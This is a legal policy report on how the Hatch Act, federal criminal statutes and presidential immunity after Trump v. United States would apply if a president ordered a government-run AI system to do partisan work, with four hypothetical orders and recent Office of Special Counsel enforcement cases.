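# Criminal law, the Hatch Act and partisan use of a government-run AI system after Trump v. United States

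## The problem, the laws involved and four test orders

If a president of the United States ordered a government-run artificial intelligence system to work for a political party, no single statute would determine which law the order broke or who could be punished for it. The Hatch Act, which Congress passed in 1939 and rewrote in 1993, limits political activity by people who work in the executive branch. It is meant to keep political motives out of the work of career civil servants, as Federal Times explained in *The Hatch Act* (2020). Separate criminal statutes protect elections, federal money and agency records on private people. In *Trump v. United States* (July 2024), the Supreme Court restricted the use of any criminal statute against a former president.

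Under Trump v. United States, a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core powers, which the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as the pardon power. Other official acts have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge poses no danger of intrusion on the executive branch. Official acts include conduct out to the outer limits of a president's duties, whatever the motive. Unofficial acts, including what a president does as a candidate rather than as holder of the office, have no immunity.

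According to the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*, the Hatch Act covers every civilian employee of the executive branch except the president and vice president.

Different laws apply to the person who gives a partisan order and the people who carry it out. An agency press officer who drafts party leaflets on working time can lose their job. To charge the president who asked for the leaflets, a prosecutor needs a criminal statute whose wording covers presidents and a way around presidential immunity. For most of the Hatch Act's history, this gap was probably narrower in practice than on paper, because a president who wanted ten thousand tailored letters, or a list of voters compiled from agency files, needed many people to produce them, and any of those people could refuse or later testify. With a capable AI system, a president needs far fewer people, and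 for some tasks none.

Partisan use here means using federal staff, money, data or equipment to help or harm a party, candidate or partisan group. The definition includes equipment so that it covers a president working alone at a federal terminal.

### Who runs frontier AI in the federal government

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In this report, a federal AI system is a frontier model that a US government body owns or runs, together with the computing power and data it uses. In early December 2026, no federal body was publicly known to own such a model. Agencies buy access instead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told two senators in April that agencies were going to private companies for models, the infrastructure beneath them and the systems built on top. USAi, a platform open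 to agencies across the federal government, also offers them outside providers' models.

The Pentagon rents AI on a large scale. It uses commercial frontier models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By the end of August it had added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which had offered Google's Gemini, in a rollout meant for 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, 2026). Toh and Mullins argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the military has limited capacity to control or oversee the models because it is "by and large renting access". Their clearest example is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses to pick targets. Taxpayers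 funded its development, but Palantir, a data analytics company, owns it and licenses it back to the military.

Whether an agency "runs" a model that it rents is therefore a matter of degree. An official can already type a request into GenAI.mil and get text back, and a partisan order may ask for little more than that. Bigger jobs are harder. One official told Vincent that the platform gave no programming access and no means of building agents, which are AI programs that carry out a long task by themselves. (A photograph with the same article shows the platform's task force teaching sailors to build agents in July, so the limit may not have applied to everyone.)

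The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a frontier system on the government's own machines. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an Energy Department programme that aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) presents it as a single system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI. Public money has gone into models for the mission, and *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports $320 million in awards, largely to the laboratories. But companies supply a good deal of the capability. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others put that amount in tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium.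 The data that the department advertises are scientific and very different from tax returns.

The federal government has considerable power over who may use a frontier model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attack and to work with private companies on AI security. That same month, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have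 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework behind these decisions was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). The power to keep a model from a company does not by itself let a president give the model a task.

Government ownership of AI companies was still only a proposal. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And* (2026). A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five per cent government stake in each leading company. At the end of October, Ackerman was still arguing for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the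 AI Companies* (2026). A five per cent stake would give the government a shareholder's vote, but not the access needed to operate a company's AI system.

Full government control of an AI system would add computing power and make it possible to connect a frontier model to records that agencies now keep apart. It would also remove the supplier, who can refuse. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that military software must be available for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other vendors, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters. Neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned party politics, so the episode is poor evidence that a supplier would block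 a partisan order. It is better evidence that, without contract limits, an "all lawful purposes" standard leaves the law as the only outer limit. The law on partisan use depends heavily on who gives the instruction.

### Discipline, civil penalties and crimes

Violating the Hatch Act is a workplace offence, though people often speak of it as a crime. The statute allows removal, reduction in grade, suspension, reprimand, a ban on federal employment for up to five years, a civil penalty, or some combination of these. All but the civil penalty are employment discipline, and the statute caps the civil penalty at $1,000 before adjustment for inflation. None of these penalties involves a criminal conviction or a prison term.

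Federal prosecutors bring criminal cases and must prove guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, while a Hatch Act case requires proof only that a violation is more likely than not. Unlike a Hatch Act violation, a criminal conviction can lead to prison. Some conduct violates both kinds of law. For example, a manager who threatens subordinates to make them campaign may face dismissal under the Hatch Act and a separate criminal charge for coercion.

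The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is one of three bodies that divide this work. It investigates Hatch Act complaints and advises employees in advance on what they may do. OSC cannot bring criminal charges, so the word "prosecutorial" is misleading when *The Hatch Act/Political Activities*, the housing department's (HUD's) guide for its own staff, describes OSC as an independent investigative and prosecutorial agency. OSC is also not fully independent, since the president nominates its head, subject to Senate confirmation. It is unrelated to special counsels such as Jack Smith, whom the attorney general appointed to investigate and prosecute Donald Trump.

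The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) also receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees, which matters when an order is secret. Members of the armed forces, among others, are excluded from this channel, so a sailor who saw a military platform being used for party work would have to report it elsewhere. If a disclosure involves foreign intelligence information, OSC must send it at once to the congressional intelligence committees and to the National Security Advisor, who works for the president.

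When OSC decides to seek a penalty, it files a complaint with the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a three-member body that hears the evidence, decides whether the employee broke the law and chooses the sanction. For officials whom the Senate has confirmed to policy-making posts, OSC instead sends its findings to the president, who decides what to do. The president would therefore decide whether to punish a cabinet secretary who broke the Hatch Act on the president's own instructions.

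Only the Justice Department brings federal criminal charges. If OSC finds reasonable cause to suspect a crime, it must report the matter to the attorney general, and it has no further role in the criminal case. The department has a long-standing policy of not prosecuting a sitting president, so a federal charge against a president would have to come after the term ends. Private lawsuits do little to get around this delay, because the Supreme Court has held since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* in 1982 that presidents are immune from damages for official acts.

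### Four hypothetical orders

The four orders below are hypothetical. In each, a sitting president gives the order, a federal body runs the AI system, and the system can do what the president asks. The employees involved are civilians.

In Order 1, the messaging order, the president tells staff to have the system write messages for the president's party and decide which voters should receive which version. Staff do this during office hours on federal equipment. They use no confidential government records, and the voter information is the kind any campaign can buy. The wrong, if there is one, is the use of government staff and equipment for party work.

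In Order 2, the matching order, staff have the system match Social Security, tax and immigration files with state voter rolls and build lists for the party. The lists might name likely supporters to contact or registrations to challenge. Each set of files has its own rules on who may see it and for what purpose, and some of those rules carry criminal penalties. Opening a file or giving the party a list may be enough to break them, even if the system publishes nothing.

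In Order 3, the file-search order, the system searches investigative files for damaging material on an opposing candidate, and staff pass the results to federal prosecutors. Nothing goes to the party or the campaign. The results may look to an outsider like an ordinary criminal referral, and some of them may be true and serious. Order 3 is the worst abuse of the four, but it is not the easiest to punish, because directing criminal investigations is close to the powers that the 2024 ruling protects most strongly.

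In Order 4, the solo order, the president personally types the instruction, for example to write a series of advertisements attacking a rival, and the output goes to the campaign. No employee takes part, and the people who created the president's account and keep the servers running are assumed to know nothing of the request. No one can then be disciplined under the Hatch Act. But a president who writes material for a campaign looks more like an office-seeker than in the other three orders, and a president acting as an office-seeker has no immunity.

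### From the order to a case

An allegation that the president used government AI for politics does not by itself describe an offence, so a lawyer assessing one of these orders would first ask what it requires someone to do that a statute forbids. Writing a leaflet, opening a tax file and spending an appropriation fall under different laws, and one order may involve all three.

The next step is to check whether the statute covers the person who acted. A statute may cover employees but not contractors, or it may cover "whoever" commits an act without mentioning presidents. In the second case, courts and government lawyers sometimes apply a clear statement rule, reading a general statute as not covering the president unless its text plainly includes the president. The messaging order requires separate analyses of the staff and the president, because the Hatch Act covers only the staff.

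Immunity comes third because it matters only if a criminal statute applies to the president. A staff member cannot use it as a defence to OSC's complaint, and the 2024 decision did not give aides immunity from prosecution. Whether the president is immune depends on which power the president used to give the order, and whether the president acted as office-holder or candidate.

The lawyer then has to prove the case. An AI system can leave better records than a spoken conversation. USAi, for example, has a console that shows agencies in real time how their staff use the platform. But usage figures don't show what a prompt said, and a president may control access to both the figures and the prompts. The 2024 ruling also restricts the use of official acts as evidence, even in a trial over unofficial acts.

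Finally, who would bring the case depends on who is accused. OSC would bring a case against an ordinary employee before the MSPB, and the Justice Department would be involved if there was also a crime. A case against a former president would fall to the Justice Department under a later administration, or to a state prosecutor where state law applies. Either might be working years after the order, from whatever records survive.

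## Whom the Hatch Act covers and what it forbids

The Hatch Act is in sections 7321 to 7326 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Its bans apply to "an employee", which section 7322 defines as any individual, "other than the President and the Vice President", who works or holds office in an executive agency. A president can therefore do party work in the Oval Office during working hours without violating them.

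The definition also leaves out members of the uniformed services, GAO staff and employees of the District of Columbia government. It is otherwise broad, and includes Cabinet secretaries and, according to the Office of Special Counsel, part-time staff and people on leave or furlough. Special government employees, temporary advisers who serve no more than 130 days in a year, are covered only while they are on government business. An AI expert with such an appointment could write campaign speeches in the evening and advise an agency the next morning.

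It is less clear that the Act covers White House staff, because the White House Office may not be an "executive agency" in the usual sense. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, addressed this in an opinion reproduced by Midpage, a legal research service. OLC reasoned that if the White House Office were not an agency under the Act, its staff could legally use their official authority to affect elections as far as the Act was concerned. It found "powerful reasons" to give the term a special meaning here. Section 7324 supports that reading because it contains an exception for White House staff, who would not need one if the Act did not cover them.

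An AI system is not an "individual," so it cannot violate the Act, no matter how much of the work it does. An investigator has to find a person who gave the instruction or helped carry it out.

### What employees may not do

Most federal employees may campaign on their own time. Congress wrote in section 7321 that it wanted them to take part in politics "fully, freely, and without fear of penalty or reprisal", except where the law expressly forbids it.

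Section 7323(a)(1) forbids an employee to use "official authority or influence" for the purpose of affecting the result of an election. The ban applies at all times and in all places, and senior officials are not exempt. Examples from the Office of Special Counsel include using an official title while campaigning and inviting subordinates to a political event. An investigator has to show both authority and purpose. A manager who assigns a task is plainly using authority, but the engineer who types the prompt may not be. Purpose is harder to show when the task has another plausible explanation.

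Two other parts of section 7323 could matter for AI work. Employees may not solicit or accept political contributions, and Congress defined a contribution to include "personal services" given for a political purpose. A supervisor who asks engineers to build a campaign tool is arguably soliciting a contribution. Employees also may not knowingly encourage or discourage political activity by anyone who has an application pending before their office, or whom the office is auditing or investigating. The sender of a mass mailing to the general public may not know which recipients have business with the agency, but a sender who drew the addresses from the agency's own case files would.

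Section 7324 bars an employee from engaging in political activity while on duty, in a room or building where federal officials work, while wearing a uniform or official insignia, or in a government vehicle. Political activity means activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. Leaflets that urge people to vote for the president's party clearly meet this definition, but messages that praise the president's tax plan without mentioning a party or an election might not.

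Section 7324 does not mention computers, although people often describe it as a ban on using federal equipment. When Congress wrote it in 1993, an employee using an office computer was nearly always in the office. Now an engineer can sign in to a federal AI system from home at night. The engineer is then neither on duty nor in a federal building, though the servers may be in one, so it is hard to find a breach in the text of section 7324.

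Other rules cover much of this gap. USDA's *2026 Hatch Act Memorandum Concerning Political Activities* (2026) tells department staff not to use government resources such as laptops for partisan activity, even off site and off duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Hatch Act* (2014) explains that employees may not use office computers for a campaign because the general ethics rules forbid using government property for unauthorised purposes. The engineer at home would still be breaking a rule, but if the only breach is of the ethics rules, the penalty comes from the agency's ordinary discipline and not from the Hatch Act.

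### The exception for senior officials

Section 7324(b) makes an exception that lets some officials engage in political activity on duty and in federal buildings, as long as the costs are not "paid for by money derived from the Treasury". It applies to people whose duties continue outside normal hours and away from their normal post, if they are either paid from the appropriation for the Executive Office of the President or confirmed by the Senate to posts in the United States that set foreign policy or nationwide domestic policy.

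A White House aide can therefore take a call from the campaign at work. If the aide then has a federal AI system draft the campaign's leaflets, the Treasury has paid for the computing, and the exception should no longer apply. The aide's lawyer might answer that the government pays a flat fee for the model, so a few more prompts cost it nothing. The argument has some basis, because the regulations already disregard some costs that the government would have had anyway, such as the official's salary and office. It might succeed for one leaflet, but it would be much weaker for a job that occupied a bank of servers for a week.

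Even if the party paid the whole bill, the aide would be exempt only from section 7324. Section 7323(a)(1) would still forbid the aide from telling agency staff to do party work, because doing so uses official authority over them.

### Intelligence and law enforcement staff

Congress kept a stricter rule for employees in sensitive posts, whom the Office of Special Counsel calls "further restricted". They may not take an active part in partisan campaigns or party management, even in their free time. They include staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Security Council, the Secret Service, and the Justice Department's Criminal and National Security Divisions, as well as IRS criminal investigators. The rule also covers career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service, in any agency, but it does not cover officials confirmed by the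 Senate.

These employees may still vote, give money to a campaign and attend a rally, but they may not hand out leaflets there. Section 7323(b)(4) in the U.S. Code defines "active part" by what the Civil Service Commission had forbidden before July 19, 1940. A lawyer would have to argue by analogy from the leafleting and canvassing of that period to reach a CIA analyst who spends a weekend tuning a model to write campaign advertisements. The analogy is close because both are unpaid work for a campaign, so the analyst would probably lose.

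### Penalties

In 1939, an employee who broke the ban on political activity lost their job immediately. Section 7326 now lets the Merit Systems Protection Board choose among penalties, and a 2017 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code, allows it to combine employment discipline with the civil penalty.

The civil penalty is small, even after the Merit Systems Protection Board's adjustments for inflation. PolicyRisk's *Federal Employee Board Raises Penalties to Keep Pace With Inflation* gives the maximum from July 22, 2025 as $1,365, up from $1,330. It did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding had left the White House budget office (OMB) without the October 2025 price data that the formula needs, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Dismissal is the serious threat for a career engineer, but an appointee who already planned to leave after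 the election would have little to fear from any of these penalties.

### Why the president is exempt

Congress passed the original law, *An Act To prevent pernicious political activities*, in August 1939. The Congressional Research Service's 1998 report *"Hatch Act" and Other Restrictions in Federal Law on Political Activities* links the law to abuses the Senate had investigated, in which officials used public relief money to extract political work, loyalty and contributions from people on work relief. An executive order had kept career civil servants out of campaigns since 1907, and Congress wrote that rule into statute and extended it to most of the executive branch.

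Section 9(a) of the 1939 law banned using official authority to affect elections and taking an active part in campaigns. The ban on misusing authority applied to "any person employed in the executive branch", while the ban on campaigning used the words "officer" and "employee". Congress then provided that those two words did not include the president, the vice president, anyone paid from the appropriation for the president's office, the heads and assistant heads of departments, or Senate-confirmed officials who set national policy. This exclusion only allowed them to campaign. An OLC opinion from the late 1970s quotes a later version of the statute that made the same distinction expressly, exempting White House staff only from the campaigning ban. The 1939 ban on misusing authority may still never have applied to presidents, because it is doubtful that a president counts as "employed".

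The statute gives no reason for the exemption. The best contemporary evidence is a 1954 Justice Department memo, which the Knight Institute's *Application of the Hatch Act to Top Government Executives* summarises. The memo concluded that Congress had meant to exempt policy-making officials generally. That would explain the whole list of exempt officials because, unlike civil servants, elected leaders and their chief appointees have to defend their policies to voters. Without the exemption, a law against active campaigning would have stopped a sitting president from seeking re-election. The 1939 law's penalty of immediate removal would also have caused a constitutional problem, because the Constitution provides impeachment as the way to remove a president for misconduct.

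In 1993 Congress loosened the law for ordinary employees. The Congressional Research Service reported that the merit-based civil service covered about a third of the federal workforce in 1939 and more than 80 per cent by the late 1990s. Employees also had better legal protection against coercion. A ban on their off-duty politics seemed to restrict more speech than its purpose required. Congress also removed White House staff and cabinet members from the list of people who were not "employees" and gave them the narrower exception in section 7324(b), with its condition about Treasury money. The president and vice president stayed outside the definition of "employee". That definition now governs the whole Act, including the ban on misusing official authority, so their exemption is wider than the 1939 reasons can explain.

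Defenders of the president's exemption point to the nature of the office. In an article on the Act's history, Kennedy quotes the argument that a president who runs the government around the clock cannot "take off both hats". A speech on a new bridge is both government business and an appeal for votes, and the president has no set working hours. The president also has no superior who could impose discipline. OSC already sends its findings against Senate-confirmed officials to the president, who would have to judge their own case if the Act covered the presidency.

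The two-hats argument works well against a ban on politics while on duty, since a president is always on duty, but badly against a ban on using public money for a political party. The Justice Department's OLC advised in a 1982 opinion, *Payment of Expenses Associated With Travel by the President and Vice President*, that appropriated funds should not pay for a president's political travel. The government has to decide case by case whether a trip is official or political, based on the event and the person's role in it. If officials can do this for a presidential flight, they can probably do it for computing time, which is easier to measure. Section 7324(b) is another model, because Congress let the aides it covers, who also work at all hours, mix politics with their duties provided that the Treasury did not pay for the politics.

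Discipline is a more serious difficulty, because if Congress deleted "other than the President", OSC would have a case against a president but no realistic way to obtain a penalty while that president was in office. The exemption covers only the civil rules. Kennedy notes that the criminal ban on coercing federal employees into political activity, which carries up to three years in prison, does not exempt presidents.

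### The people who would run a federal AI system

Career engineers in most agencies are ordinary employees under the Hatch Act. Someone who maintains a model for the Energy Department may campaign on weekends but may not do party work at the office. An engineer doing the same job at the National Security Agency may not campaign at all.

Most political appointees must follow the time-and-place rules, because section 7324(b) exempts only Senate-confirmed policymakers and the president's own staff. An agency's chief AI officer who did not need Senate confirmation would be bound by them, as the engineers are. Cabinet secretaries have more freedom, and several of them campaigned before the November 2026 midterms. However, *Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail. Are They Allowed To?* (Greene, 2026) reports that legal experts and advocacy groups said members of the administration had broken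 the Act.

Departments can impose tighter limits, and their leaders can later withdraw them. In 1994 President Clinton authorised the secretaries of defense and state and the attorney general to restrict their appointees' political activities. Attorney General Merrick Garland barred the Justice Department's political appointees from campaign events and fundraisers in 2022, and Pam Bondi later withdrew the policy, according to CBS News' *Pam Bondi rescinds policy banning politically appointed DOJ employees*. In October 2026 a new internal memo went further, making it easier for the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and other Senate-confirmed officials there to take part in political activities, according to PBS News' *Trump administration relaxes rules around political events for Blanche, other Senate-approved appointees* (2026).

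The exception in section 7324(b) applies to White House aides, who are also the people most likely to pass on a president's order. *Some Hatch Act restrictions loosened under the Trump administration* (Newhouse, 2025) reports a change that sends cases against these aides to the president for discipline. The president would then decide whether to punish an aide for following the president's own order.

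Military operators are outside the Act, but Department of Defense Directive 1344.10, *Political Activities by Members of the Armed Forces* (2008), forbids members on active duty to use official authority to affect an election. They also may not distribute partisan literature, conduct a poll for a partisan group, or perform "clerical or other duties" for a candidate or party committee during a campaign. Running prompts for a campaign would count as such duties, on or off shift. A breach is an offence under Article 92 of the military's criminal code, so a military operator could face a court-martial for work that would bring a civilian colleague only workplace discipline and a small civil penalty.

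The directive still has two weaknesses. Most of it does not apply to National Guard members unless they are on active duty, which here includes full-time Guard duty. It is also a departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. War on the Rocks traces it to 1969 and counts four minor revisions since, the last in 2008. That history suggests a settled norm, but it does not bind a defense secretary who wants to abandon it.

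Contractors are the largest gap in the Hatch Act's coverage. The Act applies to government employees but not to employees of federal contractors, as the Congressional Research Service explained. An engineer at an AI company who maintains a model the Pentagon rents could use it to write party messages during work hours without violating the Act. The Act also does not cover most staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories, because contractors run nearly all of the laboratories. Separate laws restrict the political use of federal money, and those restrictions generally apply to contractors that receive it.

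If the federal government took over an AI developer outright, the developer's staff would become Hatch Act employees. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2014 that an "executive agency" includes a government corporation, which Title 5 defines as a corporation that the government owns or controls. A five per cent stake would not bring the staff under the Act. Congress addressed a similar situation in 1939, when it extended the criminal ban on officials' election interference to the staff of corporations that the government controlled.

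### The four orders under the Act

The messaging order is the simplest case. Staff who have the system write messages for the president's party during office hours violate section 7324 by engaging in political activity on duty, even though the voter data are commercially available. The manager or aide who gave them the task has probably also violated section 7323(a)(1). An aide who acted alone and relied on the White House exception would have to show that the Treasury had not paid for the computing.

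Staff who carry out the matching order break section 7324 in the same way if they know the lists are for the party. Their use of official authority is also clearer, because only an official can open tax and immigration files. But an engineer who was told the job was a routine check of voter eligibility, and believed it, would not have had the purpose of affecting an election. The case would then be against whoever higher up knew where the lists were going. A separate part of the Act covers state officials who supplied the voter rolls, but only if their main job is connected with a federally funded activity. The Act has no rule on the secrecy of the files, though in 1939 Congress made it a crime to give a campaign the names of people on relief.

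The file-search order fits the Act badly. Many of the people searching investigative files would be FBI or Justice Department staff under the stricter rule, but they would be doing something close to their normal work and sending the results to prosecutors. Because nothing reaches a campaign, it is hard to say they would be taking an active part in one. Section 7323(a)(1) is the better charge because investigators use official authority when they search such files, but OSC would have to prove that they did it to affect an election. An instruction to search only for one candidate's name, sent a month before polling day, would be good evidence against the person who wrote it, but weaker evidence against an analyst who received the name with a case number attached.

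When the president gives the order alone, the Hatch Act leaves nobody to discipline. The president typed the request in a federal building, on federal equipment, for a campaign. Each of those facts would count against an employee, but the president is not an employee under the Act. The technicians who run the system knew nothing about the advertisements, so they neither engaged in political activity nor used their authority to affect an election. OSC would have a case if the president asked an aide to check the advertisements and send them to the campaign, because the aide would be an employee doing political work. OSC could then ask who had paid for that work.

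## How the Hatch Act has been enforced against senior officials

A Hatch Act case usually starts with a complaint to OSC's Hatch Act Unit. Anyone can file one, including the employee's own agency. On the form, the filer states which of the Act's bans the employee broke and whether the employee knew about the Act. According to Government Executive's *Office of Special Counsel resumes Hatch Act enforcement against former feds*, OSC received 694 complaints in fiscal 2025, up from 458 the year before, and resolved 711. The 2024 presidential election, which fell in fiscal 2025, probably explains part of the increase.

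OSC can close a complaint, send a warning letter, settle with the employee, or ask the MSPB for a penalty. A warning letter carries no immediate penalty, but it lets OSC treat a later violation as a knowing one.

The MSPB decides cases against career staff and most unconfirmed appointees, while the president decides those against Senate-confirmed officials. White House aides do not need Senate confirmation, but OSC has usually sent their cases to the president as well.

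### Findings against officials of both parties

In June 2019 OSC recommended that President Trump dismiss Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser who had repeatedly broken the Act, but he kept her on. She was the first White House aide OSC had ever recommended for removal, according to *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a nonprofit that files ethics complaints against officials of both parties.

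In 2021 OSC issued findings against 13 political officials of the first Trump administration. All of them had left office by then, according to FEDweek's *OSC Finds Hatch Act Violations by Former SSA Commissioner*. OSC also found violations by three senior Biden officials: press secretary Jen Psaki, navy secretary Carlos Del Toro and Social Security commissioner Martin O'Malley. O'Malley had said in an official interview before the 2024 election that Trump's proposals "would quickly deplete Social Security". OSC finished its report on him in April 2025, five months after he left government, and sent it to the White House although he could no longer be disciplined.

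According to CREW, presidents of both parties have almost never gone beyond counselling officials who violated the Act. A president has little reason to do more, since the violation was usually meant to help the president or the president's party. CREW's *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) cites one case that did end in discipline, that of Lynne Patton, a senior housing official in the first Trump administration. OSC announced her punishment in April 2021, after Trump had left office.

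### The 2024 change and its reversal

Hampton Dellinger, whom Biden had appointed as special counsel, tried to leave fewer of these cases to the president. The Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC's Hatch Act Enforcement* describes two changes he announced in May 2024. OSC would bring cases against White House aides before the MSPB, because the law excepts only Senate-confirmed officials and the board again had enough members to decide cases. It would also pursue former employees for violations they committed while in government, so resigning would no longer end a case. FEDweek reported that Dellinger then filed what amounted to a test case against a senior official in the Biden administration.

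Trump dismissed Dellinger within three weeks of returning to office in January 2025 and gave no reason. By statute, a president may remove the special counsel "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A district court reinstated Dellinger for that reason, but the court of appeals allowed the removal to proceed.

Members of the MSPB have the same formal protection. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep a dismissed board member, Cathy Harris, out of office while her lawsuit continued, because it thought the board probably exercises considerable executive power. A divided appeals court upheld her dismissal that December. The people who would investigate and judge a president's aides therefore have little practical protection if the president objects to a case.

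For over a year after Dellinger's removal, OSC had only acting heads, who also held other jobs. The first was Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, although press reports indicated that more than a quarter of OSC's cases came from his department. The next was Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who left the work to Charles Baldis, a former Republican Senate staffer. The Senate confirmed Baldis as special counsel in August 2026.

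In April 2025, under this acting leadership, OSC withdrew the change on White House aides, citing doubts about whether the MSPB had jurisdiction over political appointees. It also stopped filing cases against former employees. OSC resumed those cases in December 2025, after an MSPB administrative law judge ruled that the board could hear them, but it did not restore the policy on White House aides. Both policies rest on advisory opinions, which a later special counsel can replace, so an aide who leaves the White House could still face a case under the next president.

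### Two employees and six senior officials

Recent penalties in Office of Special Counsel (OSC) cases have fallen on lower-level staff. In February 2026, OSC publicised three settlements in *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions*. One employee accepted a 21-day unpaid suspension for urging a patient, during a mental health test on Election Day, to reconsider her choice of candidate. Another accepted 30 days for sending as many as ten political messages a day while on duty. A supervisor who had won a partisan election accepted 10 days. He had given up the elected post as soon as OSC told him it was illegal.

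On August 20, 2026, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) announced complaints to the MSPB against a postal worker and a Department of Veterans Affairs employee, who had both allegedly run for state legislatures despite warnings. The announcement, *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees*, alleges that the Veterans Affairs employee also used official email and government-licensed Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to make flyers and do other political work for five campaigns. This case resembles the messaging order on a very small scale. OSC could charge the conduct as ordinary political activity on duty or in a federal workplace, without a special rule for AI.

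On the same day, CREW wrote to Baldis about its unresolved complaints against six senior appointees. It had filed the first, against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in August 2025. In October 2025 it filed complaints against White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, trade adviser Peter Navarro and former homeland security secretary Kristi Noem. It added the sixth, against White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, in June 2026. Many of the complaints concern remarks at briefings and in interviews, such as criticism of Zohran Mamdani while he was running for mayor of New York, according to Government Executive's *'Glaring violations' of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026).

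CREW argues that OSC can easily review these cases because the remarks were public. O'Malley's case supports this, since OSC issued its report only about seven months after his interview. By CREW's count, that was the only report on a Senate-confirmed appointee that OSC had released since Trump's return. But the two employees' cases were also easier to judge, because running for partisan office is plainly illegal for most federal employees, whereas an official's remark about a candidate may be partly a defence of policy. CREW acknowledged that OSC had been short of money and had seen abrupt changes of leadership.

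OSC told Government Executive that it does not comment on open cases. Baldis told a Senate committee in June 2026 that OSC's Hatch Act unit had issued more than 750 advisory opinions in fiscal 2025 and taken enforcement action in dozens of cases. He promised to enforce the law "without regard to partisan considerations".

In July 2026, OSC took one day to close a complaint about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's appearance at a campaign rally, according to *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (The Steady State, 2026). The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, had filed the complaint. OSC wrote in its closing letter that it had confirmed that the government was reimbursed for a share of the travel. That is a relevant defence because Senate-confirmed policymakers may campaign if the Treasury does not pay. But when the group asked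 for the case file, it received 102 pages, of which 99 were its own complaint, and none showed how OSC had checked the payment.

More complaints followed, including one about a campaign rally speech by Attorney General Todd Blanche. By mid-September, some of the older investigations had been open for nearly a year (Newhouse, *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up*, 2026). Later that month, OSC declined to discipline agencies that had used their websites and furloughed employees' out-of-office messages to blame congressional Democrats for the 2025 shutdown, but it warned against "derogatory" messaging (Newhouse, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*, 2026).

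Days before the November midterms, the Social Security Administration and the IRS sent Americans emails that credited Trump. Law professors and a Democratic congressman raised Hatch Act concerns, according to The Dispute Index's *SSA and IRS emails praising Trump before the 2026 midterms* (2026). If OSC treats these emails as it treated the shutdown messages, the senders are unlikely to face penalties. OSC might also be reluctant to act if a president used a federal AI system to tailor such official messages to each recipient.

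### The Social Security voter data case

The closest known example of the matching order was at the Social Security Administration (SSA) in 2025. It involved staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation that Trump created that January to modernise federal technology and make agencies more efficient. Unions and a retirees' group sued to keep SSA's DOGE team out of the agency's personal records. On March 20, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred most of that access.

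On January 16, 2026, Justice Department lawyers filed a correction to what the government had told Hollander. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded it to the appeals court. According to the correction, a political advocacy group had asked two members of the DOGE team in March 2025 to analyse state voter rolls it had acquired. The group wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an SSA employee and sent it to the group on March 24. He did not put it through SSA's procedure for data exchanges, and SSA had no evidence that anyone else at the agency knew about it.

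SSA Commissioner Bisignano (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee that the signer was the acting chief information officer, who left on June 18, 2025. SSA discovered the agreement that November, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit, and referred both people to OSC on December 23.

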